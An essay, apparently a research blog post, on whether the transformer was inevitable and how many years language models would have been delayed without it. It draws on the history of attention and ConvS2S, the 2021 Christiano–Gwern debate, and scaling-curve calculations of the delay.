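Hardware pushed researchers toward parallel designs. Uszkoreit told the investment firm a16z that, as far as he knew, Google never trained its recurrent translation system on all the available data because the algorithms were too slow. On search problems with a thousand to ten thousand times more text, the team found that crude networks ignoring most word order could beat LSTMs. The crude networks trained 10 to 20 times faster, and sometimes 100 times faster, so they could learn from far more examples.

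Noam Shazeer, another of the inventors, described a related problem in The Batch's *AI Transformed*. When a chip multiplies a single vector by a weight matrix, it spends 99 percent of the time reading the matrix from memory. With a transformer, the chip can read the matrix once and apply it to every position in a text, but an LSTM has to process many texts at once to get the same benefit, and memory limits how many it can process. Anyone training large language models on the same chips would have faced this problem.

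Many groups were trying to make sequence models more parallel. DeepMind built ByteNet, and Facebook built ConvS2S. Łukasz Kaiser, who later helped invent the transformer, had worked on parallel convolutional models at Google. James Bradbury and colleagues had combined convolution with a simplified recurrence, and other researchers had made the recurrence linear. Facebook also released the code for ConvS2S, so others could have modified a fast, working system instead of building their own.

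Researchers often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telephone, but their list cannot show how likely a repeat discovery is, because it omits everything that only one person found. Attention is a more relevant example. In September and October 2014, groups in Montreal, at DeepMind and at Facebook each published a network that looks up stored vectors by their content. According to Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism*, Dzmitry Bahdanau has said that the Montreal group developed the idea without influence from the others, and that the idea was inevitable once graphics processors were good enough.

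The writer Gwern argues in *You Could’ve Invented Transformers* that one can reach the transformer by fixing one problem after another:

1. Begin by counting short sequences of words. Rare sequences are a problem, so represent words as vectors that let similar words share evidence.
2. Learn those vectors with a network that predicts the next word from the last few. To cover more words without a separate weight for every position, slide the same filter along the text, which is convolution.
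3. Spread the filters out to reach further back. Distant words still have to pass through many layers, so let every position mix directly with every other, using fixed weights.
4. Add residual connections so that deeper networks can train.
5. Let the mixing weights depend on the words themselves, first nearby and then across the whole text. This gives self-attention.
6. Add position information, because self-attention ignores order, and split the attention into several heads.

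The sequence is persuasive as an explanation because each step solves a problem left by the previous one, but it is weaker as evidence about history. Gwern wrote it to teach the design and acknowledges that the real discovery took a great deal of trial and error. Step 3 uses MLP-Mixer, which dates from 2021, and step 5 includes dynamic convolutions, which date from 2019, so researchers in 2017 would have had to invent both to follow this path. Gwern also calls the move from dynamic convolutions to self-attention the trickiest step, and ConvS2S still lacked it.

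### Reasons for doubt

About 25 years passed between fast weights and the transformer, mostly because the computers of the 1990s could not have trained a large model of any kind. The last part of that delay is harder to explain by a lack of computing power. In March 2015, memory networks already had keys, values, dot products, a softmax and repeated lookups, and other researchers were training LSTMs on several graphics processors. But nobody published a deep stack of layers in which every word attends to every other until 27 months later.

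Even Bahdanau, an expert on attention, had not thought of using it as the core operation for learning representations, according to remarks quoted by Turing Post. His belief that attention was inevitable therefore does not easily extend to the transformer. When the transformer paper came out, however, he immediately told colleagues that recurrent networks were dead.

The inventors recall both surprise and luck. Llion Jones said at a 2024 panel reported by NVIDIA that the team began removing parts of the model, expecting it to perform worse, and was surprised when it improved. Shazeer joined after overhearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention. NBC Chicago (2024) reports that Illia Polosukhin built what may have been the first transformer after a brainstorming lunch.

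These accidents probably affected the details more than the main idea. The paper credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, and by Uszkoreit's account, slow training had been a clear problem for about two years. Shazeer contributed the scaled scores, the multiple heads and the sine-wave position encodings. If Shazeer had taken another route that day, the first transformer might have had one head and translated a little worse. It might also have trained so badly without the scaling that the team gave up on it, but the paper's ablations didn't test removing the scaling.

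In the a16z interview, Uszkoreit gave a different reason to doubt that the result was easy to reproduce, describing the transformer as the product of many contributions that were "all necessary", including fast software, better optimizers and the earlier work on attention. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, similarly credits the 2017 team with finding a combination of attention, normalization, training recipe and hardware-friendly dimensions that worked on real text. This is a fair objection to the idea that fast weights were already a transformer. It is less convincing as an objection to the idea that Facebook was close in 2017, since Gehring and colleagues had also built fast software, stabilized a deep network and tuned it on the same translation tasks.

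In hindsight, researchers look closer to the transformer than they were. Calling the vectors in a memory network "keys" and "values", or writing fast weights in the notation above, applies later vocabulary to earlier work. If the connection between fast weights and self-attention had been obvious, researchers would have proved the equivalence before 2021. It is also easy to forget that other approaches looked promising in early 2017, such as deeper convolutional networks and faster recurrent ones.

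Sasha Rush, who was developing translation software at the time, said in Stanford's *Podcast episode* that the transformer's usefulness for translation was immediately obvious, but that Rush could not have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning. A rival could therefore have found a similar design and treated it as just another translation system. But a large improvement on a standard translation test would have attracted attention anyway, and OpenAI took only a year to adapt the transformer for its first GPT model.

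### Which kind of design was inevitable

People who call the transformer inevitable may mean the exact 2017 design, some model that applies attention to a whole text in parallel, or any sequence model that can make use of large amounts of compute.

The transformer could have used a different number of attention heads, something other than sine waves to encode position, or a different placement of normalization, and still worked. Developers have since replaced the last two in most language models. These choices mattered little in the long run, since Gundlach and colleagues measured less than a threefold gain from the main later changes combined.

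Without the transformer, researchers would have had another model to scale almost immediately, because ConvS2S already trained in parallel. It used 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP for English-to-French translation, more than six times as much as the larger transformer. Linear recurrent networks were another option, and researchers have since trained one with nearly 10^23 FLOP. But a model that can use more compute doesn't necessarily use it well. When Narang and colleagues replaced self-attention with dynamic convolutions, the loss rose from 1.84 to 2.05. ConvS2S therefore supports only the broadest claim of inevitability, that researchers would have had some model to scale.

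The evidence also suggests, though less conclusively, that someone else would have found a parallel attention model. Other groups had the components, a reason to combine them, and the necessary hardware, and even an imperfect version would probably have beaten the best convolutional system. No other group is known to have been about to publish one, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the transformer appeared only a month after ConvS2S, and rivals then had no reason to keep looking.

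The earlier steps give a rough idea of the delay. Researchers took 16 months to go from attention for translation to self-attention in an LSTM, 5 more to reach attention without recurrence, and another 12 to reach the transformer. If a rival had needed one more step of similar difficulty, a comparable design would have appeared between late 2017 and late 2018. The wait could have been longer, since the step after memory networks took 27 months, and the same interval from June 2017 ends in September 2019. A delay of one to two years therefore seems most likely, and three years would not be surprising. A delay of a decade would require many well-funded groups to overlook a small change to their existing systems.

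## Language models in a world without the transformer

A rival group would probably have built something like the transformer within one to two years. How much that wait would have delayed language models depends on what developers could have done with existing designs and whether anyone would have kept paying for larger training runs. The writer Gwern and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about both in 2021. Later measurements allow a rough estimate of the delay.

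### The 2021 dispute

The dispute began in the comments on a published conversation between Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, and thought the switch from LSTMs to transformers fit this pattern because its measured effect was not that big. Christiano would have been surprised, however, if a single innovation had turned a method that did not scale into one that did.

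Gwern replied that the transformer had done exactly this. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and Gwern thought this was because larger ones made poor use of extra compute. Gwern cited Kaplan's 2020 comparison, in which LSTMs fell behind on later tokens, and speech experiments by Droppo and Elibol, in which the LSTM's loss fell more slowly. In Gwern's version of history without the transformer, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent counterpart to GPT-3, sees little improvement and stops. Other companies then have no success to copy, and recurrent models stay small for years. Gwern argued that nobody had to guess at this outcome, because no recurrent network that scaled well had appeared.

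Christiano answered that nobody can observe what would have happened without the transformer, and that the outcome would have depended on what other researchers tried instead and how well it worked. Attention combined with LSTMs was already popular when the transformer appeared, so he also asked whether Gwern was imagining that attention never caught on, or that everyone used it for translation but nobody thought of self-attention.

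Christiano was right that the scarcity of large LSTMs by 2021 was weak evidence that they couldn't have worked, because after 2017 anyone who wanted to train a large language model had a good reason to choose a transformer. Newer recurrent designs have since made productive use of nearly 10^23 FLOP. Gwern's view also seems to have changed. After GPT-4's release in 2023, Gwern described transformers as basically better-optimized recurrent networks, and wrote that successful architectures become much alike at large scale as long as signals pass through them without exploding or dying out.

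Gwern's prediction about money is harder to dismiss, because it could hold even if recurrent models kept improving, as long as they disappointed the people paying for them.

### Smooth progress or sudden jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky cared about the transformer because they disagreed about how abruptly AI might become much more powerful. If large gains come from many small steps, the last systems before a dangerous one should be only slightly weaker than it, and people would have some warning. But if a small team can find one idea worth years of ordinary progress, there may be little warning.

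Christiano's proposed test was that, as a field grows, it should become surprising for a clever idea to help more than a fourfold increase in compute, which is about one year's growth in training budgets. The transformer seemed to exceed that threshold in translation. From the results in the 2017 paper, Christiano estimated that it cut the compute needed by roughly 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French, and accepted that gains of this size counted against the smooth view. Another commenter reworked the same results and got estimates ranging from no reduction to more than 300-fold, depending on which systems were compared.

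Yudkowsky thought older, pre-transformer designs would probably have failed or leveled off if scaled up even to the size of the first GPT. Christiano replied that almost anything developed at one scale works badly at much larger scales unless people keep adjusting it. Later work on image recognition supports Christiano, since convolutional networks kept up with transformers once researchers modernized them.

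Gundlach and colleagues come closer to Yudkowsky, describing algorithmic progress as more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains Yudkowsky's view that progress can look continuous in retrospect, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't at the time. The transformer partly reversed this pattern. Its 77-fold gain in efficiency, equivalent to three years of compute growth, looks abrupt in retrospect, but in 2017 most people saw a better translation system, and the benefits for other tasks emerged over several years as developers trained larger models.

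### Three versions of history

Christiano's question about what to remove has at least three answers:

- **Late paper.** Vaswani and colleagues do not publish in 2017, and another group finds a similar design later. All earlier work stays in place.
- **No self-attention.** Networks can attend from the text they are writing to a source text, as translation systems did from 2014, but no sequence attends to itself.
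- **No attention.** Networks never look up stored vectors by content. Developers have recurrence and convolution.

Supposing that the transformer paper came out later requires the smallest change to history. Removing self-attention also means removing two 2016 models that used it, an LSTM and a sentence-comparison model, and supposing that nobody has the idea again. Removing attention altogether means undoing the work of three groups that published within weeks of one another in 2014. A strict version also has to exclude the fast weights of the early 1990s, which perform nearly the same operation.

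The published gains apply to different versions of a world without the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM without attention, so their 77-fold and 352-fold gains apply to a world with no attention at all. Google's translation system GNMT did have attention, so the roughly ninefold saving over it is a better guide to a world that lacks only self-attention. The 7.2-fold estimate fits neither world exactly, because Ho and colleagues compared transformers with a mixture of LSTMs, other recurrent networks and state-space models (a family that includes Mamba).

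### How long extra compute would take to close the gap

Suppose an older design needs G times as much compute as a transformer for the same result, and training budgets grow g-fold a year. After T years, budgets have grown by a factor of g^T. The older design catches up with today's transformer when g^T = G, so:

T = ln(G) / ln(g)

| Gain from the transformer | Delay if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year |
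|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (statistical fit) | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 9 (translation, against GNMT) | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 77 (LSTM experiments, extended to 2017 budgets) | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 352 (the same, extended to 2023 budgets) | 4.2 years | 3.6 years |

The second column uses the growth rate for notable models, and the third uses Epoch AI's rate for frontier language models since 2020. The choice of rate matters much less than the size of the gain.

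Ho and colleagues equated the same 7.2-fold gain with nearly two years of progress because they measured it against the pace of algorithmic improvement rather than the growth of compute. Without the transformer, both algorithmic improvement and compute growth would presumably have continued. Removing the transformer from their 22,000-fold total for algorithmic improvement leaves about 3,000-fold over nine years, or 2.4-fold a year. Combined with compute growth, that makes effective compute grow about tenfold a year, which shortens the delay to about ten months. This estimate assumes that the other algorithmic improvements did not depend on the transformer.

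The formula also leaves out training speed. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, a large GRU trained a little less than half as fast as a transformer on passages of 4,096 tokens. At 4.1-fold annual growth, a twofold slowdown on the same chips would add about six months.

### A gap that widens with compute

A single value of G gives the same delay for every later model. If the gap grows with compute, the delay grows too. Let the gain be G₀ in 2017 and rise in proportion to C^b, where C is the transformer's training compute. For a transformer trained t years later, the delay is:

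T(t) = ln(G₀) / ln(g) + b · t

In the fitted curves, loss above the floor falls as C^−0.089 for the 2017-style "retro" transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, so b is about 0.33 and each year of compute growth adds four months to the delay. The delay is 3.1 years for a 2017 transformer, 4.1 years for a typical one from 2020, and 5.1 years for one from 2023. The 5.1-year figure is higher than the 4.2 years in the table because the 352-fold gain applies to transformers with a poor balance between parameters and data.

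GPT-3 was much larger than a typical model of 2020, so it needs a separate calculation. Training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. By the Chinchilla formula, a transformer with a better balance of parameters and training tokens could have reached the same loss with about a third of that compute. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match GPT-3's loss, more than 900 times the compute GPT-3 used. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, developers would have waited just under five years for that much.

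These numbers are only as reliable as the curves, which come from experiments that stopped around 10^17 FLOP. The GPT-3 calculation extends the LSTM's curve by more than nine orders of magnitude. For a transformer trained with Grok 4's budget, the same method gives a 45,000-fold gap and a delay of 7.6 years, but it extends the LSTM's curve by 14 orders of magnitude.

### Budgets that depend on results

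The calculation so far assumes that training budgets would have grown as fast without the transformer. Data from the early years offers some support for this. Epoch AI found in 2022 that the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so the trend was seven years old when the transformer appeared. But Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending, and companies increase spending when they expect it to pay off.

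If budgets grow only h-fold a year without the transformer, the shortfall accumulates. Transformer developers have g^t times their 2017 budget t years after the histories split. To match them T years later, users of the older design need G times as much, so h^(t+T) = G · g^t, and:

T = (ln(G) + t · ln(g)) / ln(h) − t

The table applies this to a transformer trained three years after the split, with g = 4.1 and a fixed gain. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth, larger numbers of chips account for about 40 percent of the increase among the ten largest models. The middle row excludes that part, which leaves compute growing 2.33-fold a year. The last row assumes compute grows only at the rate of Moore's law, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 32-fold in ten years, or 1.41-fold a year.

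| Compute growth without the transformer | Delay if G = 7.2 | Delay if G = 77 | Delay if G = 352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year | 1.4 years | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2.33-fold a year (no increase in the number of chips) | 4.3 years | 7.1 years | 8.9 years |
| 1.41-fold a year (faster chips only) | 15 years | 22 years | 26 years |

Slower investment can therefore matter more than the architecture's efficiency. Losing a 7.2-fold efficiency gain with slower budget growth causes a longer delay than losing a 352-fold gain with budgets unchanged.

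Whether investors would have held back is conjecture, but the scaling curves provide some evidence. GPT-3 used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2. On the fitted curves, an increase of that size lowers the loss above the floor by 36 percent for a 2017-style transformer and 29 percent for an LSTM. A laboratory that knew only LSTMs would have gotten most of the improvement that a transformer would have given it for the same increase. Joel Hestness and colleagues had also published power laws for LSTM language models in 2017, so the argument for scaling did not depend on the transformer. If the curves hold, Gwern's story of a $10 million run that goes nowhere is too pessimistic.

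But GPT-3 impressed people with its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, not with its loss. Gwern remarks in *You Could've Invented Transformers* that small experiments do not make this ability obvious in advance. A recurrent network with a small memory is particularly weak at finding details in earlier text, so an LSTM with GPT-3's loss might have been much less impressive. This is the best argument for Gwern's side, and comparing loss curves cannot refute it.

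The cost of each step also matters. Christiano pointed out in the 2021 conversation that a hundredfold increase in compute is easy when it means spending $1 million and very hard when it means spending $10 billion. At the time, no deep-learning laboratory was close to covering its costs, and investors were betting on future success. A laboratory could have paid for a GPT-3-sized run out of curiosity, but none could have sustained the budgets of 2026 without customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

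Without the transformer, the money spent on language models might have gone to something else. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* considers the possibility that transformers delayed human-level AI by drawing resources away from approaches such as reverse-engineering the neocortex, but gives this only about a 20 percent chance.

### What a substitute would change

These delays all assume that developers keep using the same older design while they wait for more compute. If a design as good as the transformer appears d years late, developers can use it with the chips they have by then, so language models are at most about d years behind, provided that investment has kept up.

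Language models could even catch up quickly once the transformer arrived. The gap between the curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer grows about 1.6-fold with each year of compute growth, so a transformer that arrived two years late would have brought a gain of about 190-fold at once, instead of 77-fold. Gwern similarly argued in 2021 that the longer the field went without transformers, the more unused potential its compute would hold. A late discovery would have made progress look more like Yudkowsky's jumps, even if the later systems were no different.

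Gradual improvements to recurrent networks could also have produced substitutes for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that other architectures might take similar effort. Without the transformer, much of that effort would have gone into recurrence. Each tenfold improvement in the LSTM's efficiency would shorten the delay by 1.6 years, so one such improvement would reduce the 4.2-year delay implied by the 352-fold gain to about 2.5 years. The improvement may well have been more than tenfold, because newer recurrent networks with 7 billion parameters predict text about as well as transformers of that size. But nobody knows how long researchers would have needed to find those designs without transformers to learn from.

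### GPT-3 and the systems of 2026

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, almost three years after the transformer. The dates below are for a model that predicts text equally well, and they assume that compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year:

| Version of history | Model at GPT-3's level | Systems of late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late paper | Mid-2021 to mid-2022, or sooner | Up to two years behind | Conjecture about when a rival would have succeeded |
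| No self-attention | Around the end of 2021 | About a year and a half behind, or more if the gap widens | Calculation from translation results; conjecture that they carry over to language models |
| No attention | Mid-2023 to early 2025 | Little better than GPT-3 | Calculation from small LSTM experiments, extrapolated very far |

If the transformer paper had been published late and every later step had taken as long as it did in reality, GPT-3 would have come out one to two years later. Some of those steps would have gone faster, because the chips would already have been available and researchers could have used recurrent models to learn about training on large amounts of text. By 2026, the delay might have shrunk to a few months.

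The dates for the world without self-attention depend on an untested assumption about how the ninefold saving over GNMT changes with scale. Developers could also have partly remedied recurrent networks' poor memory by treating the prompt as a source text and the answer as its translation, which would have let the model attend to every word of the prompt while writing. That might have been enough for answering questions about a document, but it would have been less suitable for today's agents, which write long sequences of actions and have to consult what they wrote earlier.

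An LSTM without any attention, trained with as much compute as Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP), would predict text only slightly better than GPT-3. Better data and post-training could make it more useful than GPT-3 was in 2020. But the calculation assumes that investors would have funded a run that large after seeing nothing better than GPT-3, and without the revenue that later models earned. Budgets would probably have stopped growing well before that point, unless researchers had found a better recurrent design first.
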